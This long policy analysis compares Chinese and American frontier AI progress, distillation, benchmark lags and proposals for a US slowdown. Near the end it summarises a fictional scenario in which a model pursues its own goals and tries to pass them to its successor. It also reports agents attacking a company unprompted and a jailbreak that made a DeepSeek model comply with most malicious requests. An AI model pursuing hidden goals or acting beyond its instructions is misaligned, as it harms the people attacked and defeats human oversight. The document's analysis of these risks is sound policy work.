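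DeepSeek, which began as the AI research unit of a Chinese hedge fund, connected about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the American export controls. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Mint's *Don't look now, but China's AI is catching up fast* reports that DeepSeek previewed a similar model two months later.

DeepSeek's V3 followed in December 2024. According to the company's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 57 days on 2,048 of them. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2023 could have done the same amount of computation in 27 hours. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and stock markets fell around the world.

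DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the cost of building a frontier model. If the final training run took between 10 and 23 percent of research compute, the range that Denain and Wu found at other laboratories, the whole programme would have cost $24 million to $56 million at the same rental rate. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites an estimate of $1.6 billion. That figure is closer to the cost of owning all of DeepSeek's hardware, which the company also uses for other models and to serve customers.

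DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026 and is now moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. V4's test scores are weak evidence about Huawei's chips, because US government testers ran the model on Nvidia hardware.

Two other Chinese companies now compete with DeepSeek for the lead. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, but it had dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

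### Following costs less than leading

A laboratory that knows a method works can skip much of the search for it. Suppose a leader spends 90 units of compute on experiments and 10 on the final run, roughly OpenAI's split in 2024. A follower that skipped two-thirds of the experiments would need 40 units instead of 100. Nobody knows the true fraction, and Denain and Wu's spending data gave only weak support for the idea, but DeepSeek's quick answer to o1 is a good example. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI fellow, said in the article that Mint carried that DeepSeek's speed in working out the approach had surprised many of his colleagues.

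Laboratories behind the frontier also learn the leaders' methods. The AI Futures Project argues that algorithmic secrets leak easily because rivals can read papers, query a finished model and hire the people who built it. It thinks this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. American laboratories have also adopted several Chinese techniques.

Hiring probably helps China less than publication does. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. A few of those who returned hold important positions, including the head of Moonshot.

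Distillation transfers skills more directly. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes several such projects. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. The method saves compute because the developer obtains a hard answer once and can reuse it many times.

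American companies allege distillation on a far larger scale. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports that a White House memo in April described tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

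Distillation helps mainly with post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to do particular tasks well, and much less with pretraining, which builds the model's basic abilities from huge amounts of text. But post-training now uses more compute than pretraining. Qian cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67 to 7 percent. If Chinese laboratories divide their compute similarly, distillation saves them much more now than it did when DeepSeek trained V3.

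Chinese laboratories also design their models to need less compute. A Tencent model from November 2024, divided into "experts" to save compute, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1, and outside researchers estimated that training it took a tenth as much compute. Z.ai claims that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

Efficient design helps explain how a laboratory with few chips can train a strong model. It is less helpful in explaining why the lag is so short, because American laboratories can use the same designs. If a published method halves training costs for everyone, the ratio between the two countries' training capacity stays the same. AI Futures Project also thinks that American models released around the same time as R1 probably offered better performance for their price.

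### Concentrating compute in one project

CSIS pointed out that a single model depends on the compute one laboratory can gather. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 America had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent. But Google had only about 15 percent, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent.

In the group's scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 until one national project has 10 percent of the world's compute. The leading American project has 15 to 20 percent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. If both sides' compute grew fourfold a year, the Chinese project would reach the American project's current level in three and a half to six months, which is close to the three to six month lead in the scenario.

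China has not yet pooled its chips this way. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance each keep their own, and the smaller laboratories are short of compute. Pooling therefore explains little of today's short lag, but it could shorten the lag in future even if China made or imported no extra chips. Because pooling would not change the national compute gap, a government that tracked only that gap would miss it.

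In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, compared chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or supply many customers. Similarly, a shortage of compute limits a country's best model less than it limits how many strong models the country can train and how many people can use them.

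Chinese companies have struggled to run their models for users. Users of Moonshot's Kimi K2 complained in 2025 that it was extremely slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model because it could not have served it properly, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. This is one reason Chinese laboratories release their models' weights, the files needed to run them. Other companies, including foreign ones with plenty of Nvidia chips, can then run the models for users.

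The shortage also slows research, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January that daily demand already took up the vast majority of its compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Heim's distinction will matter less as AI models do more of the research, because a laboratory that can run fewer copies of its model will then get less research done. Heim also expected export controls to have more effect as training runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might require 300,000 Huawei 910Cs.

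### How far behind the Chinese models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). This is the most carefully documented estimate of the gap.

CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−δ))), which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. It finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting cyber, software, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning equally. It then looks for an older American model with the same ability as a given Chinese model.

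It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4's closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests.

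| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (questions mostly secret) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (questions secret) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 71% |

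DeepSeek's V4 is close to the frontier on familiar public tests but far behind on the two tests whose questions developers can't easily train on. CAISI, which ran the evaluation, is part of the US government and so has a stake in the result, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had reached a record low of about 3 percent. A figure like this is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on which tests went into it. In the table, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 3 points in school mathematics and by 34 on PortBench.

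Other estimates in months mostly agree with CAISI's. Epoch AI calculated in January that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed on par with one from the previous December, a lag of six months, though only four in cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models lag by three to six months.

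In late November, Tom's Hardware suggested that the Chinese laboratories' lag could grow to nine months because of limits on chips and distillation. It gave no method, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. It also reported that the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap came from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

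The main dissent came after Kimi K3's release, when Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the model had overturned the idea of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 had been at the frontier only weeks before.

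The gap looked larger in cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average. K3 could therefore have been weeks behind on a general index but many months behind in cyber capabilities, which governments care about.

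These estimates also depend on timing, because the lag is shortest just after a Chinese release and grows until the next one, as K3's fall from third to ninth place shows. If a laboratory releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average age would be six months, so the average lag would be three months longer even if each model were just as close to the frontier at release. Releases by other Chinese laboratories would offset some of that increase.

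Public comparisons probably understate the true lag because they leave out models that American companies have not released. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, said in January that the gap might actually be widening for this reason. In CAISI's July tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not generally available, scored 57 percent on the browser-attack benchmark, compared with 41 percent for the best public model in the comparison and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. Chinese companies hold models back too, but if an American company waits four months to release a model and a Chinese company waits one, comparing release dates makes the lag look three months shorter than it is.

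### How much Chinese progress comes from American progress

mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter essay on slowing AI, asks whether America could slow the whole world by slowing itself. If Chinese laboratories depend on American models for most of their progress, China would slow down soon after America did. If they depend on them for little, China would continue at nearly its present speed and pass America once it had made up the lag. The cases in between need a mathematical model, which comes in the next section.

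People in Washington tend to think Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distilling American models. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Both wanted stronger measures against theft, so they had reason to stress it. Other sources, who have reasons to play distillation down, give it less weight. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, and Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in its architecture.

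The steady lag is some evidence, though not proof, that Chinese laboratories depend on American ones. A follower that learns from the leader has less to learn as it gets closer, which tends to keep the gap constant. But the gap would also stay constant if the two countries worked independently and improved at the same speed.

K3's weakness in cyber tasks may be better evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause. American companies block many answers about hacking, so a model trained largely on copied answers would be strong in general but weak at hacking, as K3 is.

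Later evidence counts against this explanation. According to the House committees' report, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had never been generally released, so Z.ai would have had great difficulty copying it. If the developer is right, Z.ai reached a comparable level within about five months in an area where American companies were withholding answers. Z.ai might still have learned general coding skills from American models and built on them.

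The important question for a slowdown is how fast Chinese laboratories would progress without new American models. Even an exact count of copied training data wouldn't answer it, since a laboratory may copy answers only because copying is cheap. If it lost access, it could pay experts to write examples or have its own model produce and check them. A laboratory that got half its training data from Claude might then slow down by much less than half.

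If the United States stopped developing AI, Chinese laboratories would quickly lose some advantages, because they would have no new American results to reproduce and no stronger models to copy. But they could keep studying the models already released for some time, and they would still benefit from efficient design, concentrated compute and their own research. If American companies instead continued their research but released nothing, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy while the American lead kept growing in private.

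Chinese laboratories seem to depend substantially, but not entirely, on American work. They have repeatedly reproduced American advances within months, which is hard to explain unless they learn from them, but they also produce methods that Americans adopt. The evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on this dependence. The mtslive essay, which leans towards strong dependence, calls its own case speculative and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

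### What the new limits could reveal

The events of autumn 2026 may provide such a measurement. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and in November the US government restricted the rental of advanced chips abroad. Chinese laboratories are therefore losing some of their access to American models while American companies keep advancing.

Limits on distillation already seem to be slowing Chinese laboratories. One person familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that better safeguards had partly caused the delay of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that was due in November. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Both accounts are anonymous, and a late laboratory has reason to blame outsiders, but the accounts would be surprising if distillation contributed little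 to the laboratories' progress.

Limits on distillation and on rented chips should affect Chinese models at different times. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation limits would affect intermediate releases first, because those depend on post-training. Limits on rented chips would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If intermediate models such as GLM-5.4 turn out weak in the next few months, the distillation limits are the likelier cause. If they perform well but the 2027 flagships are late or disappointing, a lack of compute is the likelier cause.

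Comparing companies could also help separate the causes. Anthropic accused both Moonshot and Z.ai of distillation, but the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot relies more on rented chips, while Z.ai has been working with Huawei. If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Z.ai does, the shortage of compute is probably the main reason.

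The rate at which Chinese models improve on a fixed set of tests would be a better measure for this purpose than the lag, which also grows when American laboratories speed up. On CAISI's scale, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month, and Chinese models must have gained about as much for the lag to stay steady. If Chinese models now slowed to 30 points a month while American models continued at 60, the lag would grow from 8 to 14 months within a year. In that case, the lost compute and lost access to American models would together account for about half of China's earlier speed.

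That result would still be an imperfect guide to an American slowdown. It could understate Chinese laboratories' dependence on American models, because Moonshot can turn to Google and Meta now but would have no newer American models to copy if all the companies stopped. It could also overstate that dependence, because the safeguards cut off existing models that a slowdown might leave open to copying, and Chinese laboratories are losing rented chips at the same time.

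Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Chan thinks the real benchmark will be the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips. He expects the lag to widen in the near term, but China to become less vulnerable to American restrictions over time. A strong model trained on Huawei chips, with little help from Claude or GPT, would be the clearest evidence yet that China could keep advancing if America stopped.

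## A slowdown by the United States alone

How long the United States could stop advancing its models without losing its lead depends on how much of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from American work rather than their own research. A slowdown can also be partial, and the safety rules that American legislatures have debated so far would cost developers very little.

### What ordinary safety rules cost

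In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties.

To estimate the cost of testing, Alexander started with the budgets of two nonprofits that already do similar work, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company like OpenAI. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for rules that might come next, such as outside audits. Together,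 these would reduce a tenfold lead in compute to about 9.8-fold.

A 2 percent loss is very small. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it grows 2 percent in about five days. Alexander acknowledges that his estimate for a single rule could be off by a factor of ten, but even a 10 percent loss would equal only about 25 days' growth.

Chip policy has much larger effects. Alexander cites Institute for Progress projections of the compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with continued smuggling, and only about twice as much if the US government also approved the chip sales then under discussion. The Chinese government has since kept most of those chips out, but the comparison still shows that a politician worried about the compute gap should care far more about chip sales than about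 safety testing.

The estimate covers only rules for companies that train models, and it does not apply to rules meant to slow research down. Alexander thinks laws aimed at users, such as Colorado's requirement that institutions assess their AI systems for discrimination every year, could do more harm by discouraging schools and small businesses from using AI at all.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

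In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The AI Futures Project responded on 5 August with proposals that the US government could adopt alone and later extend to other countries. The project wrote them in about a week and calls them tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary halt. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments. They would keep earning money from their existing models. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government can enforce something more flexible.

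Under a second proposal, companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research because much research is both, so the group would make companies publish the code and results from the 25 percent, with limited exceptions. A company that used the 25 percent for capability research would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors.

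Alternatively, the government could let companies use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months ago. This would matter most if AI were greatly speeding up its own development. Anyone who doubts that will happen should also expect the rule to do little harm.

The group prefers a cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit such as 1 percent a month. The group admits that this is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. But it thinks even 1 percent could be hard to achieve, and it likes that a company could move faster whenever it had good evidence of safety. The main weakness is that the assessors' judgments would be subjective, so companies could lobby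 the assessors, and a government could use the judgments to punish a company it disliked.

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, had already described a company using its lead to slow down. The leading American company, OpenBrain, starts out three to nine months ahead of its rivals and later suspects that its best model, Agent-4, has goals of its own. In one of the two endings, an oversight committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain restricts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in outside experts, who discover that the model has been trying to pass its goals on to its successor. The company replaces Agent-4 with weaker models that people can understand better. OpenBrain gives up some of its lead to gain time to find and fix the problem, which is also the aim of the 2026 proposals.

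### Why a six-month lead could last a year

The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America halted AI development. It expects China to slow down because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and after a halt there would be less and less left to copy.

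The group gives no calculation, but Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has turned the idea into a formula. Suppose the follower gains *a* points of capability a month from its own research. It also closes a share *d* of the remaining gap, *G*, through diffusion, so its total gain is *a* + *dG* a month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

months, where *G* is the gap on the day of the halt and ln is the natural logarithm. To see why, add *a/d* to the gap. The sum shrinks by the same proportion every month, and the follower has caught up when it has fallen from *G* + *a/d* to *a/d*.

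A follower that had been keeping pace before the halt was *G*/(*a* + *dG*) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* = *dG/a* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If the lag is six months and catching up takes twelve, this expression equals 2 and *u* is about 3.9, so diffusion provides about 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader stops.

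This table shows the catch-up with an initial gap of 100 points.

| Months after the halt | Gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion | Total monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. If all its progress had come from its own research, it would have kept gaining 16.7 points a month and caught up in six months.

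The 80 percent figure follows from the AI Futures Project's twelve-month estimate, so it isn't evidence for that estimate. The figure also depends heavily on the lag. Gan calculates that if China needs twelve months to catch up, diffusion must provide 94 percent of its progress with a four-month lag, but only 58 percent with an eight-month lag.

The same formula can also start from the share of progress that comes from diffusion and give the catch-up time.

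| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time with a 6-month lag | Catch-up time with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 8 months |
| 25 percent | 7 months | 9 months |
| 50 percent | 8 months | 11 months |
| 80 percent | 12 months | 16 months |
| 90 percent | 15 months | 20 months |

The evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories depend substantially on American work, but it doesn't show exactly how much. The United States could plausibly halt for twelve months before losing its lead, especially if Chinese laboratories are closer to eight months behind than six. It is also plausible that the lead would last only eight or nine months, in which case a government that planned a twelve-month halt would have lost it by the time it resumed.

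The compute gap gives another reason to suspect that twelve months is too long. In the full version of Gan's model, a developer's own research speeds up as its compute grows and as AI models help with the work. A twelve-month catch-up time fits the model only if the follower's own research is as weak as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. China has far more than that, roughly 8 to 20 percent of American compute, depending on whether smuggled and rented chips count.

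Gan also models stronger followers with the same six-month lag. A follower whose own research runs at 27 percent of the leader's pace catches up in 9.1 months, and one at 42 percent catches up in 7.6 months. The model assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so these followers would have about one-fourteenth and one-sixth of the leader's compute. If Chinese laboratories used their chips as productively as American laboratories do, they would therefore catch up in closer to eight or nine months than twelve. They probably get less out of each chip, because Huawei's software is hard to use and memory is scarce, so catching up would take somewhat longer.

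### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down can keep its lead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Diffusion alone cannot put the follower ahead, because the follower has nothing left to copy once the two are level.

If the leader advances at a steady pace *v*, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/*d*. In the example above, the leader was gaining 16.7 points a month. The next table shows what happens if it chooses a slower pace and keeps to it.

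| Leader's monthly gain | Where the gap settles | Time the leader could then halt |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7 | 100 | 12 months |
| 10 | 50 | 8 months |
| 5 | 12 | 3 months |
| 3.4 | Approaches zero | Almost none |
| 2 | The follower overtakes after about 18 months | None |

The leader could cut its speed by 70 percent and never fall behind. But it would then have only three months in which it could stop completely, for example after discovering that its newest model was dangerous. A government that wants to be able to halt in an emergency should therefore be careful about how much of its lead it gives up beforehand.

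The AI Futures Project's compute minimums would bring the United States close to that position. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so cutting capability research to 5 percent of compute would be roughly a tenfold reduction. Under the square-root assumption, progress would slow to about a third of its pace, or 5.3 points a month in the example. The gap would settle at about 14 points, enough for a halt of just over three months. In practice the slowdown would probably be milder, because published safety research would also improve capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes this would be worth another 5 percent of compute.

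### Early and late slowdowns

Gan also estimates how much safer each kind of slowdown would make the world. The scenario begins when AI can do all of a laboratory's software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the leader gets from the first point to the second in 18 months.

The danger in each month is (h + k × speed) × e^(−S), where h is the danger from using models at the current level of capability, k is the danger of each further step up, and S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at 5 percent of compute cuts the danger at any later level by about 64 percent. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which a leader at full speed crosses in the last three months.

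The figures below give the chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control when the follower races at full speed throughout. Because of rounding, the risks from the leader's AI and the follower's AI don't always add up to the total.

| What the leader does | Total risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Halts for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
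| Halts for 12 months and moves all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Uses 5 percent of compute for capability and 25 percent for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |

Most of the benefit of a halt comes from the safety research that companies do during it. If they instead use all their compute to serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, the halt lowers the risk only from 80 to 71 percent.

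The risk ceiling does so badly because it has little effect while models are weak and slows the leader mainly once they become dangerous. By then the follower has nearly caught up but has done less safety research, so both countries run very dangerous systems for a long time. Without a follower, the same ceiling would have cut the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent.

This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that a slowdown is most valuable late, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI models are good enough to help with safety work. That argument is sound for a single developer, or for two countries that slow down together, but a country acting alone has to weigh it against how close the follower will be by then. Gan's ceiling also stays fixed whatever the follower does, while the AI Futures Project would relax its limit if China accelerated, so the 97 percent is best read as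 a warning against a ceiling that ignores China.

All these percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 percent risk at full speed from the AI Futures Project's worked example, where the estimated risk under a risk cap is about 40 percent. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause also reduces the risk to about 40 percent. Because the model assumes that a pause greatly reduces risk, its comparisons between rules are more informative than the 29 percent figure.

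The results also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk is 99 percent in a race and 94 percent with the twelve-month halt. With the halt, the risk falls to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as quickly as the leader normally does. On these assumptions, an American pause achieves little unless China also makes its AI safer.

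If the transition takes the leader 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best time to halt becomes about 15 months in. Halting then leaves a 49 percent risk, compared with 87 percent in a race. The AI Futures Project is confident that strong pacing should begin around the time AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether strong pacing should begin today.

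### Whether the leader can recover a spent lead

One objection is that a country can use up its lead only once. In Gan's scenario, the follower has caught up after twelve months. If the leader then needs more time, it can't stop again without falling behind.

The usual reply is that the leader's compute keeps growing while it waits. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much this helps. If compute doubles every six months, a laboratory that waits a year has four times as much. It could then follow the same development path using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. It would reach each level of capability a year later than it would have at full speed, but with far more safety knowledge.

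The follower's compute grows as well, so the reply works only if the leader keeps its advantage in chips. In the 100-point example, suppose the leader returns to its old speed when the follower catches up. The leader then gains 16.7 points a month against the follower's 3.4, though diffusion starts again as the gap opens. It regains half of its old lead in about five months and four-fifths in a year. The leader can therefore recover its lead in models if it still has its lead in compute. But it would be vulnerable in the meantime, and would recover more slowly if the follower's own research was stronger than Gan assumes.

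In a more extreme case from Gan's main scenario, a leader that halts for 36 months while the follower continues is overtaken but still finishes first, in month 39.6. This offers limited reassurance, because the follower has the better models for about two years and could use them, and because the result depends on the follower's own research being as weak as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute.

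The reply also assumes that companies keep buying chips during the halt. Gan treats the growth of compute as given but acknowledges that pacing could change the incentive to invest. Companies would still earn revenue from customers, but their models would age while Chinese competitors released better ones every few months. Investors might still pay for new data centres if they knew when research would resume, but an open-ended halt would make that less likely.

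The AI Futures Project answers the objection differently, arguing that racing may not preserve the lead either. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so China could steal a far more capable system soon after they built it. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead once AI became very powerful. This is a good argument for improving security, but it supports a slowdown only if companies would otherwise neglect security or be unable to improve it quickly enough.

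The group also expects Washington to speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. But new models take months to train, so the United States would have to resume well before China caught up. It would also need to know about unreleased Chinese models. So if China needed twelve months to catch up, the United States could halt for somewhat less than twelve months.

### The Institute for Progress on whether to slow down

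The day after the AI Futures Project published its proposals, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) took a more cautious view in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper for the Institute for Progress. They find "pacing" too vague to endorse as it stands and worry that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures.

Under one proposal, the government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. It would encourage companies to move chips and staff to other work only if they crossed those thresholds. The companies could then serve more customers, build new applications or work on safety. AI might still improve much faster under this system than it does today. The Institute for Progress does not argue that current automation justifies using the system yet.

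In practice this is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's compute minimums, since both would shift compute from capability research to customers and safety. The two groups differ more on how confident they are that slowing down is worth it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist and colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, partly because the government might regulate badly.

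They also worry that rules for American companies alone could put those companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, and they want policies that don't systematically penalise the more cautious country. They don't estimate how long such rules could last before China caught up, so they don't directly dispute the twelve-month figure.

Seven of their 23 recommendations would extend the American lead, giving the United States more time to manage the risks. These include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against distillation and theft. They also want American intelligence agencies to watch Chinese laboratories much more closely, because any plan to resume development when China gets close would require it.

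## Anthropic's position: keep chips from China and slow down

Anthropic wants Washington to tighten controls on China's access to chips, and it wants American companies to develop AI more slowly. Most people who fear losing to China support tighter controls but oppose slowing down. Anthropic connects the two policies by arguing that a longer lead over China would give American developers time to be careful. That works only if the controls can lengthen the lead by a useful amount, and if developers then spend the time on safety instead of racing further ahead.

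### The May paper and the September essay

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, compares two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US government has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has nothing similar to them until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the government has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

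Anthropic argues that better algorithms can't replace compute, because laboratories need compute to run the experiments that produce them. As AI models do more of this research, a lead in chips should turn into a growing lead in algorithms. The company thinks Chinese laboratories have kept up only by using smuggled and rented chips and by distilling American models, so it expects the lead to grow if Washington stops these practices. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" but doesn't show how it calculated that figure.

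Anthropic mainly fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for repression and war. It also thinks a close race makes AI less safe, because companies skip tests to release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate them. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

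The May paper doesn't propose using the lead to slow AI development. In its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, and Anthropic wants Washington to promote American AI abroad. Democracies would use the time the lead gives them to set rules for AI and negotiate with Beijing from a stronger position.

Four months later, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had concluded that AI was speeding up its own development. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He writes that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from a slowdown, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

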